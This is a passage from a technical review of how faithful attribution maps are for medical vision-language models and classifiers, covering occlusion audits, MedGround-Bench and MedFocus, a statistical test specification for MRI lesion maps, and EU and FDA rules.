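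- **Box overlap.** On 637 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, they measured how much the patches with the highest attention overlapped with the radiologist's box. They compared this with the overlap for shifted and randomly placed boxes.
- **Mask overlap.** On 643 samples from CheXlocalize, they compared several kinds of map with radiologists' outlines, using relevance mass accuracy and the pointing game among other measures.
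- **Patch occlusion.** They covered one patch of the X-ray at a time with grey and recorded the change in the model's margin, $\delta = m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{occluded}}$, where $m$ is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They then calculated the rank correlation between each patch's attention and its $\delta$.

MedGemma failed the box test. The original version's attention had an overlap of 0.037 with the true boxes, against 0.042 for shifted boxes and about 0.05 for random ones. The occlusion test on PadChest gave these results:

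| Model | Correlation between attention and occlusion effect | Share of occlusion effect inside the box | Share of attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, LoRA on 5 layers | −0.050 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, LoRA on all layers | −0.168 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

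The negative correlations are statistically clear but very weak. Even a correlation of −0.168 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the patches' ranks. On another collection, VinDr-CXR, the three MedGemma versions had slightly positive correlations of 0.053 to 0.061. The safest conclusion is that attention carries almost no information about which patches matter, not that it marks the wrong ones.

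LLaVA-RAD looks best in the table, but this is probably misleading. According to the audit, 99.1% of its answers were the same without the image, so its attention correlates with an effect that hardly exists. The audit takes that figure from earlier work by the same researchers, but the April 2026 version of that work's main benchmark paper gives text-only results for MedGemma and CheXagent and not for LLaVA-RAD. The paper does omit LLaVA-RAD's PadChest results because the model was so biased towards "yes", which fits the audit's explanation.

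The occlusion map may also be unreliable as a standard. RISE, a variant of occlusion that uses random masks, should agree with it at least moderately, but the correlation for MedGemma was only about 0.01. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute this to the models barely responding to random masking. If so, the effect of a single patch may be mostly noise, and even a faithful map would correlate poorly with the occlusion map. But noise alone wouldn't explain why several methods had clearly negative correlations.

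### The comparison with ordinary classifiers

Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that their tests aren't at fault, because the two classifiers "pass the same protocol". Their own tables provide only limited support for this:

| Measure | DenseNet121 | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the map inside the radiologist's mask | 0.209 | 0.214 (best version) |
| Pointing game | 37.5% | up to 51% |
| Pointing-game gain over a shuffled comparison | 12.5 points | 17.1 points (LoRA on 5 layers) |

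DenseNet's map is no better than MedGemma's best maps on any of these measures. In an insertion test, restoring patches in the order of DenseNet's map improved the area under the curve by 0.024 over a random order. This improvement was statistically significant, but the differences for the vision-language models also reached 0.024.

The classifiers are also missing from the occlusion table, although according to a figure caption, they passed all three tests. The audit therefore doesn't show that a good map would get a positive correlation in the occlusion test. Running the same test on DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps would have been a simple way to find out.

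Some of the maps were clearly useless. Attention rollout on MedGemma hit the radiologist's mask in 0.3% of cases, and Qwen3-VL's attention never hit it. But MedGemma's better maps located disease about as well as Grad-CAM on an ordinary classifier, so the two kinds of model differ much less than the audit suggests.

A model with a poor heatmap may still rely on the diseased region. CheXagent provides no attention map that the researchers could use, so they covered the radiologist's box and compared the effect on the margin with the effect of covering a random area of the same size. The difference was close to zero (0.038) on PadChest, but it was 0.568 on VinDr-CXR, where CheXagent's answers did depend on the marked region.

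### Fewer flips without better grounding

Researchers call a model's answer grounded if it depends on the part of the image that shows the finding. A tester can easily measure consistency by rewording the question and counting how often the answer flips between "yes" and "no". If consistent models were also well grounded, this test would be a convenient way to check grounding.

The trouble is that a model that ignores the image can be perfectly consistent. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, found this out while trying to make MedGemma-4B less sensitive to wording. They first trained it only to give the same probabilities $p$ and $p'$ for two versions of a question, by minimising

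$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[D(p\,\|\,p') + D(p'\,\|\,p)\big]$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero whenever the two sets of probabilities match, including when the model always says "yes", and the model soon did exactly that. Adding a penalty for wrong answers solved the problem. Flips fell from 14.6% to 4.4% of questions, while accuracy changed little (84.2% before and 82.3% after).

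The later audit found that such training made MedGemma's attention maps much more plausible but no more faithful. With LoRA on all layers, the map's highest point fell inside the radiologist's mask 42.9% of the time, up from 7.2%. But the map's correlation with the occlusion effect fell from −0.098 to −0.168, and up to 77.9% of the answers were the same without the image.

A larger model can be less sensitive both to rewording and to changes in the image. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a benchmark of reworded questions, compared MedGemma-27B with MedGemma-4B. Rewording changed the larger model's answer on 9.4% of questions and the smaller model's on 18.2%. Replacing the X-ray with a blank image left the answer unchanged 85.0% of the time for the larger model and 66.4% for the smaller one. Replacing it with a different patient's X-ray changed the answer 19.6% of the time for the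 larger model and 30.8% for the smaller one.

These figures suggest that the larger model relies more on the question, but they don't prove it. Suppose 15% of patients have the finding, and a model classifies every X-ray correctly and answers "no" for a blank image. Its answers would match its blank-image answers 85% of the time. Swapping in a random patient's X-ray would change the answer in 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or 25.5%, of cases. A perfectly accurate model could therefore produce figures much like MedGemma-27B's. Swaps with known labels, as in the test by Lotfinia and colleagues, avoid this ambiguity.

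A model can become more consistent without relying less on the image. *PSF-Med* used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into individual features, and found a feature that responded to how a question was phrased. Setting this feature to zero in MedGemma-4B reduced flips from 15.6% to 10.8% and agreement with the blank-image answers from 66.4% to 63.1%. Accuracy dropped by 1.3 points.

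Accuracy is no better than consistency at showing whether a model's answers depend on the image. *Beyond Accuracy* (a study of medical reasoning models, not the EEG study of the same name) trained two versions of a model that both reached 63% on the same benchmark. One still got 51% with blank images. The other changed only 29% of its answers when the researchers shuffled the images, down from 43% before the training.

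### MedGround-Bench and MedFocus

One way around the image-use problem is to test heatmaps only on questions where the answer demonstrably depends on a known region. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built a benchmark called MedGround-Bench on this principle and published it in May. They started with 6,170 questions about findings that experts had marked with boxes, drawn from three collections of chest X-rays. For each of six models, they kept a question only if it passed three filters:

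1. The model answers the original question correctly.
2. The answer flips when an image generator, RadEdit, removes the finding from the marked region.
3. The answer stays the same when RadEdit edits everything outside that region instead.

This left 3,940 samples, 1,880 with direct answers and 2,060 in which the model reasoned step by step. The researchers used them to test 11 existing attribution methods and a new one of their own, MedFocus, which works as follows:

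1. Find 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung or the heart's outline, by matching the X-ray to a normal one with known regions.
2. Black out the box around each region in turn, and around four left–right pairs such as both lungs.
3. Calculate how much less likely the model's original words become. For words $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the original image $x$ and the image $\tilde{x}_c$ without region $c$, the score is

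$$\Delta_c = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\ \log p(y_t \mid x) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{x}_c)\big)$$

where each probability also takes the question and the earlier words into account.

4. Mark the region with the highest score, or the whole image if no region's score corresponds to a fall in probability of more than 25%.

The table shows the average intersection over union with the experts' boxes for direct answers.

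| Method | ImaGenome | PadChest-GR | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 33.0% | 14.9% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 22.7% | 7.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 20.3% | 8.5% |
| Occlusion | 22.2% | 20.6% | 13.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7% | 13.1% | 9.4% |
| Attention rollout | 2.7% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

### A map that marks everything

Gradient-weighted attention appears to be the best of the existing methods on ImaGenome, but it marked nearly the whole image, so it covered practically all of every correct region (99.9% recall). The score of such a map roughly equals the share of the image that the correct region occupies, here about 39%.

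A map with no information about the disease therefore beat Grad-CAM and all the other existing methods on both ImaGenome and PadChest-GR. Without this comparison, Grad-CAM's 34% might look like a partial success.

Xiong and colleagues checked whether their fixed cutoff for turning heatmaps into boxes was unfair to existing methods by choosing a better cutoff for three of them. This raised the average scores to between 25.3% and 26.4%. The same control as before, marking nearly everything, gets about 26.3% on the same samples, so the improved scores were no better than those of a useless map.

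Intersection over union penalises a map for marking only part of the region, so the maps could still have contained information. With the original cutoff, 44.9% of the area that occlusion marked was inside the correct region, compared with 45.4% for MedFocus and about 26% for the whole image. By this measure occlusion was nearly as good as MedFocus, whose advantage came from covering more of each region.

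MedFocus should also be compared with a stronger control than the whole image, such as a map that always marks both lungs. That map might do very well because the experts' annotations cover part of the lungs in 767 of the 804 samples, but it isn't among the 11 methods the researchers compared. MedFocus's 11 regions come from ImaGenome, and it included the left lung in its answer for 75% of that dataset's samples and the right lung for 74%. On VinDr-CXR, where the correct regions are much smaller, it beat occlusion by only 1.2 points.

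### Which questions survive the filters

The six models answered 6,170 questions both directly and with step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 74,040 attempts. Only 5.3% of these passed all three filters. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered the 2,108 VinDr-CXR questions directly, just 30 attempts passed. The highest pass rate was 20%, for MedGemma-1.5 with step-by-step reasoning on ImaGenome.

Because so few samples survived, some may have done so by chance. Suppose that an edit anywhere in the image flips a model's answer 5% of the time. The chance that the first edit flips the answer and the two background edits don't is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 4.5%. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 5.4% of the VinDr-CXR questions it had answered correctly survived, which is barely above that rate. For MedGemma-4B on ImaGenome, 34% survived. Independent random flips could produce at most 15%, whatever the flip rate, so most of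 those samples are probably genuine.

The filters also remove questions if the model can reach the same answer from another part of the image, or if it relies on a global feature such as the width of the heart relative to the chest. On ImaGenome, findings that spanned more than two anatomical regions made up 27.8% of the original questions but 44.7% of those that remained. Large regions are easier for a broad heatmap to match. The scores therefore apply to questions where one area, often a large one, determines the answer, and may not apply to the other 95%.

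Comparisons between models are also unreliable because the set of questions kept differs for each model. MedGemma's maps scored higher than those of general-purpose models, but they were for a different set of X-rays.

### Does the benchmark favour MedFocus?

MedFocus looks for the region whose removal most lowers the probability of the answer. MedGround-Bench keeps questions for which removing the marked region changes the answer. The method and the benchmark therefore define importance in nearly the same way, which could give MedFocus an unfair advantage over methods based on gradients or attention.

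The similarity can't fully explain MedFocus's lead, because Occlusion and RISE also cover parts of the image and scored well below it overall. Replacing the black boxes in MedFocus with RadEdit also lowered its average score from 37.9% to 32.3%. If MedFocus had benefited from imitating the benchmark's edits, using the same image generator should have helped.

But black boxes may have helped for the wrong reason. Every finding in the benchmark is present, so the correct answer is always "yes". MedGemma-1.5, one of the six models, answered "no" to noise and photographs in the test by Lotfinia and colleagues. If other damage to the image has a similar effect, blacking out a large area will lower the probability of "yes" whatever it contains, and MedFocus will tend to choose the lungs. As a control, Xiong and colleagues also blacked out another area of the same size. The average probability of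 the original answer was 0.22 with the chosen region blacked out and 0.57 with the other. However, MedFocus had chosen the region because blacking it out had the largest effect, so some difference was guaranteed.

MedFocus is still a natural choice for a radiologist who wants to know which region would change the answer if it were missing, because it works by removing regions. But its score on MedGround-Bench is weaker evidence that it would also do well in a different kind of test, such as adding the finding to a healthy X-ray.

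### Explaining a chain of sentences

When a model reasons before answering, a tester must choose which words the map should explain. Xiong and colleagues used the whole text, which can make the map highlight regions that didn't affect the decision. Suppose the model writes 50 words of reasoning and then "yes". Blacking out the lungs lowers the log-probability of each of the 50 words by 0.05, for a total of 2.5. Blacking out the heart lowers only the log-probability of "yes", by 1. MedFocus would mark the lungs, although only the heart affected the answer.

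The same arithmetic may explain why MedFocus fell back on the whole image much less often when models reasoned step by step. The researchers suggest that reasoning makes models use anatomical evidence more consistently, but a region needs a total score of only 0.29 to avoid the fallback. Over 50 words, that is an average drop of less than 0.006 per word, so a longer text can pass the threshold even if the model depends no more on the image.

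Explaining only the final word has the opposite problem. Once the model has written "the heart is enlarged", the answer "yes" may follow from that sentence, so covering the heart in the image may make little difference to the answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) adapts a test from text-only models, altering the written reasoning in clinically meaningful ways to see whether the answer changes. If replacing "enlarged" with "normal" reverses the answer, the tester should make the heatmap for the sentence about the heart instead of the final "yes".

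## Writing attribution tests into a specification

Choosing between deletion tests, expert outlines and planted signals requires knowing what the map is for. Haufe and colleagues argue that researchers usually design an attribution method first and then look for data on which it seems useful, so its successes may be coincidental. They propose to start from users' needs instead, in six steps. For a model that estimates the volume of white-matter lesions in a brain MRI, the steps might look like this:

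1. **Find out what users need to know**, through interviews, questionnaires or panels with several professions. A radiologist might ask which spots the model counted as lesions.
2. **Turn the need into a formal problem.** For example, mark every lesion whose replacement with healthy tissue would lower the estimate.
3. **Design a method** that solves this problem.
4. **Analyse the method mathematically**, for instance to see whether it marks suppressor variables.
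5. **Validate it on data with known answers.**
6. **Improve other qualities**, such as robustness.

Nobody can formally prove that the problem in step 2 matches what the radiologist wanted, so Haufe and colleagues recommend that mixed teams agree on the problem. The analysis in step 4 may show that the question can't be answered from the available data. Their example is advice on which inputs to change to get a different outcome, which generally requires full knowledge of how the data arose.

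Robustness comes last because a robust map can still be wrong. For a medical product, though, it makes more sense to combine the last two steps and test whether the map is *correct* under each difficult condition, rather than whether it stays the same. A robustness specification like the one Xian and colleagues propose can supply the conditions. Neither group has published this combination, and it is untested.

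### A specification for lesion maps

Suppose the model consists of a frozen encoder and a small trained head that outputs a volume in millilitres. The software colours every spot where the attribution score exceeds a fixed cutoff, and radiologists read in the manual that the coloured spots are lesions that raised the estimate. The manual's statement combines a claim about what the model used with a claim about what is in the brain, and the two claims need different tests.

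The developer should check the attribution method before testing individual patients. After the head's weights are randomized, the new maps should resemble the originals no more than maps of different patients resemble each other. The method should also find the right structure when a second head on the same encoder predicts a corrected brain measurement. If it fails either check, the developer needs another method.

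The specification itself could then have these four entries. All the numbers are illustrative, and each threshold applies to every case.

| | Influence | Location | Scanner vendor | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | The spots raised the estimate | The spots are lesions | Both claims hold for four named vendors | The spots are lesions even if the patient moved |
| **Cases** | 59 patients with lesions, one random spot each | 59 patients with lesions | 59 patients per vendor, on different machines | 59 patients with lesions, scanned while still and while moving |
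| **Shift** | None | None | Vendor | Motion artefact |
| **Test** | Replace the spot with realistic healthy tissue and rerun the model | Compare the spots with two radiologists' agreed outlines | Repeat both tests | Compare the spots on the blurred scan with outlines from the still one |
| **Control** | The same edit on an unmarked healthy area | Another patient's map | As in the two original tests | A second still scan |
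| **Measure** | Fall in the estimate, minus the control's fall, per ml replaced | Share of the marked volume inside the outlines | As in the two original tests | Share of the marked volume inside the outlines |
| **Threshold** | At least 0.5 | At least 0.80, and above the control | The same, for each vendor | At least 0.70, unless the software hides the map |
| **If it fails** | Remove the map or change the method | Stop calling the spots lesions | Hide the map for that vendor | Hide the map at a lower level of movement |

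For the influence test, suppose the model estimates 12.0 ml. Replacing a marked spot of 1.5 ml lowers the estimate by 1.3 ml, to 10.7 ml, and the control edit lowers it by 0.1 ml, to 11.9 ml. The result is (1.3 − 0.1)/1.5 = 0.8, so this case passes.

The location test uses another patient's map as its control. White-matter lesions are common around the ventricles, so maps that marked this area in every patient would often be partly right.

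The thresholds should depend on how much error the radiologist can tolerate, but disagreement between experts limits how strict the thresholds can be. If only 85% of the volume that one radiologist marks lies inside another's outlines, requiring 95% from an attribution map makes little sense.

A map that marked only one lesion out of ten could still pass all these entries. If the manual says that the map shows *every* lesion the model counted, the developer should also replace all the marked spots at once and check that the estimate falls close to zero. Another entry should test people without lesions, whose maps should have no spots. The specification should also limit how often the software may hide the map, for the same reason that it limits refusals.

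Testers should record the error in the model's estimate alongside each map result. If the maps fail on one vendor's scans but the estimates are accurate, the hospital can use the model without the maps. If the estimates are also inaccurate, the model itself has a problem, and hiding the maps would only conceal it.

For this task, the developer could avoid much of this work by using a model that outlines each lesion and adds up the volumes. The outlines would then be part of the calculation, and the radiologist could check them directly. An attribution map is more useful when the output is, for example, the risk of dementia, which can't be calculated from outlines, but the location test then has no known answer.

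### Why 59 cases

If a map really fails in 5% of cases, the chance that $n$ independent cases all pass is $0.95^n$. For 59 cases this is 0.048, and for 58 it is 0.051. So 59 passes out of 59 show with 95% confidence that the map fails in fewer than 5% of cases. For a different maximum failure rate $p$, the number needed is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

This gives 29 cases for a limit of 10% and 299 for a limit of 1%.

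A test that allows no failures often rejects good maps. A map that fails in only 1% of cases has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59. Allowing a few failures makes the test fairer, but it needs more patients for the same confidence:

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing with a true failure rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

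The developer has to choose a row before the test, because starting with 59 cases and adding more after a failure would give a bad map extra chances to pass.

**Several scanners.** Suppose the developer tests 60 scans, 15 from each of four vendors. The attribution maps never fail for three vendors but fail 12% of the time for the fourth. There is a 15% chance that all 60 scans pass. A larger mixed sample wouldn't solve the problem, because the overall failure rate is 3%. The claim that it is below 5% is true, but it isn't much use to a hospital with the fourth vendor's scanner.

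Fifteen passes for one vendor only rule out failure rates above about 18%. To rule out rates of 5% or more, the developer needs 59 cases per vendor, or 236 in total. This is enough if the product must pass for all four vendors, because a vendor with a failure rate of 5% or more then has less than a 5% chance of passing. If the developer can drop the vendors that fail and advertise the rest, the risk of at least one false pass can reach 18%. Using 86 cases per vendor keeps that risk below 5%.

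If no failures are allowed for any vendor, however, a map with a 1% failure rate on each vendor's scans would pass all four tests only 9% of the time. With 153 cases per vendor and three failures allowed, it would pass 75% of the time, but the developer would need 612 patients in total.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten lesions in one brain aren't independent, and neither are ten scans from one machine if a fault in that machine affects them all. In the extreme case where each machine's scans either all pass or all fail, 59 scans from six machines amount to six cases, and six passes are compatible with failure on up to 39% of machines.

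### Developers and researchers need different entries

Suppose one hospital treats many people with multiple sclerosis and uses a make of scanner that the other hospitals don't. Its patients have more lesions than average, so the model may learn to raise its estimate when it detects that scanner's noise. A faithful map might then mark the empty space around the head. That map would fail the location test for radiologists, but a developer looking for shortcuts needs to see it.

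A scientist might use a different model, such as one that predicts dementia, to look for unknown signs of disease. The entries for these two users could look like this:

| | Developer looking for shortcuts | Researcher looking for signs of disease |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | The maps reveal a shortcut if the model relies on one | The marked regions are associated with the disease |
| **Cases** | 50 heads that rely on a planted noise pattern and 50 that don't | New patients and similar healthy people |
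| **Shift** | The pattern no longer predicts the answer | Other hospitals and scanners |
| **Test** | Count how often the maps mark the pattern | Measure the marked regions without the model |
| **Control** | The 50 heads that ignore the pattern | Unmarked regions of similar size |
| **Measure** | Detection rate and false alarm rate | Difference between patients and healthy people |
| **Threshold** | At least 90% and at most 10% | A significant difference, corrected for the number of regions tested |
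| **If it fails** | Don't use clean-looking maps to clear a model | Describe the regions as inputs to the model, not signs of disease |

Each case in the developer's test is a trained head, not a patient. Training 100 heads on a frozen encoder takes little compute, but they all share that encoder, so the result may not carry over to another one. The developer should also include a diffuse shortcut, since attribution maps can miss one even when they reveal a sharp hospital tag.

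If no brain region were associated with the disease, testing 101 regions at the usual 5% level would still produce about five false discoveries. A simple correction divides the level by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0005. If the map has singled out five regions in earlier data, the researcher only has to test those, at a level of 0.01. A good map is therefore useful for narrowing the tests, even though it doesn't prove anything about the disease.

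The researcher should also prefer a method with the statistical association property, because testing a suppressor would waste one of the five tests. Haufe and colleagues name PatternGAM and PatternLocal, which extend the Pattern method to non-linear models and have the property under certain conditions. Neither would suit the developer, who needs to see suppressors too.

### Changes that void a pass

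A passing result applies only to the combination of model, attribution method and display that was tested. The table shows which tests a developer should repeat after changing any of the three.

| Change | Tests of the output | Checks of the attribution method | Map tests on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| New head, fine-tuning or new prompt | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| New attribution method or settings | Keep | Repeat | Repeat |
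| New cutoff for colouring spots | Keep | Keep | Repeat |

A new head may use different parts of the embedding, even if it predicts the same quantity. Fine-tuning can also change the encoder. Models with similar accuracy can have attribution maps of very different quality.

**Prompts** are harder to control. Xian and colleagues point out that only the provider can change a model's weights or architecture, which is expensive, while users can easily change the prompt. A hospital could therefore invalidate a passed test by rewording its standard question, without the provider knowing. The provider could show attribution maps only for a fixed set of tested prompts, or test many paraphrases and claim no more than those results support.

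**The attribution method** includes its settings. Sarpong and Commey list five choices that define a method:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference input
- the path from the reference to the real input
- the distribution of any random changes to the input
- the rule for passing scores back through the network

The specification should record each attribution setting that applies, because two programs that run integrated gradients can produce different maps. Switching methods can change the map even more. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

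Testing repeatedly on the same cases also makes a pass less reliable. If a developer tries five methods that each fail in 5% of cases, the chance that at least one passes all 59 cases is about 22%, assuming independent results. Adjusting a method until it passes on the same patients makes the pass even less reliable. The developer should choose the method on other data and keep some patients in reserve for testing later versions.

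### What EU and US rules require

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Diagnostic MRI software usually falls into this group. Two articles of the Act are particularly relevant:

- **Article 13** requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include information that helps to explain the output, where applicable.
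- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

Neither article mentions attribution maps or sets a test for them. A manufacturer could try to meet Article 13 without a map, by providing clear instructions and error rates for different kinds of scan. But if the product shows a map, a misleading one would make the output harder to interpret correctly. EU device law also requires a device to perform as its manufacturer intends, so a manufacturer who says that the map's coloured spots mark lesions should expect to have to prove it. This is an inference from general rules, which don't specify which test to run.

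The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them for medical devices and other regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. They apply to the separate list of high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027. A system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Fine-tuning the encoder could well count as a significant change, which would bring an older product under the Act as well as voiding its test results.

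Technical standards may eventually provide the details. A manufacturer that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by then, and the others were still in development.

The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise EU device law and amend the AI Act's list of regulated products. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that the proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. The same day, TÜV-Verband,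 a German association of testing companies with an interest in the outcome, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance called *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its data, test performance in relevant groups of patients, and check that users can understand and operate the device. The draft sets no test that an attribution map has to pass, and FDA guidance isn't legally binding. But if a device shows users a map, it would be sensible to include the map in the performance and usability tests. The proposal by Lago and colleagues for evaluating explanations came from FDA researchers but isn't agency policy.

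US law also lets the FDA authorise certain future changes in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they may bring. The attribution tests would fit into such a plan alongside the tests of the output.

### Should the map be there at all?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue against requiring explanations for models in clinical use. An attribution map may show where the model found its evidence, but the doctor still has to guess what the evidence was. People tend to assume that the model used what they would have used. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore think that current methods can't tell a doctor whether the decision about one patient is right. They recommend testing the model's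 performance thoroughly, including at other hospitals, as a more direct way to make it safe. They accept that explanations can help developers find faults.

Much of the evidence from medical images supports them, but there are at least three replies.

One reason to include attribution tests is that performance tests can miss shortcuts. Even tests at other hospitals won't expose a shortcut that exists everywhere, such as recognizing a collapsed lung by the drain used to treat it. This is a good reason for developers to look at attribution maps, but not for showing them to radiologists. The argument is weakened by the fact that maps don't reliably reveal shortcuts that nobody suspects.

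A second reply is that the value of an explanation depends on the setting. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, examined a system that detects cardiac arrest during emergency calls and concluded that the value of an explanation depends on factors such as who the users are and what role the system has in the decision. This fits with writing separate entries for each user, but it doesn't show that any particular attribution map helps.

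The strongest reply is that average performance doesn't help a doctor recognise the cases the model gets wrong. If the lesion model is accurate for 90% of patients, a radiologist would like to know whether the current patient is one of the other 10%. A map that marks an old stroke as a white-matter lesion could reveal the error. In principle, a doctor with a map could do better than either the doctor or the model alone.

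So far there is little sign that this happens reliably. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies that found no relation between explanations and how well people and AI performed together, and one in which people accepted the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. They also warn that people may adjust their own judgement to fit a wrong explanation. A well-tested map could still help radiologists, but a developer shouldn't assume that it will.

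The specification could include an entry for this as well. One group of radiologists would review 100 scans with the maps, and a similar group would review the same scans without them. The estimates would be wrong for 30 of the scans. Suppose the group without maps corrects 12 of the 30 wrong estimates and wrongly changes 2 of the 70 right ones, while the group with maps corrects 15 and wrongly changes 9. The maps have led to three more corrections and seven more new errors. Unless missed errors are much more harmful than new ones, the developer should remove the maps, even if they have passed every other test.
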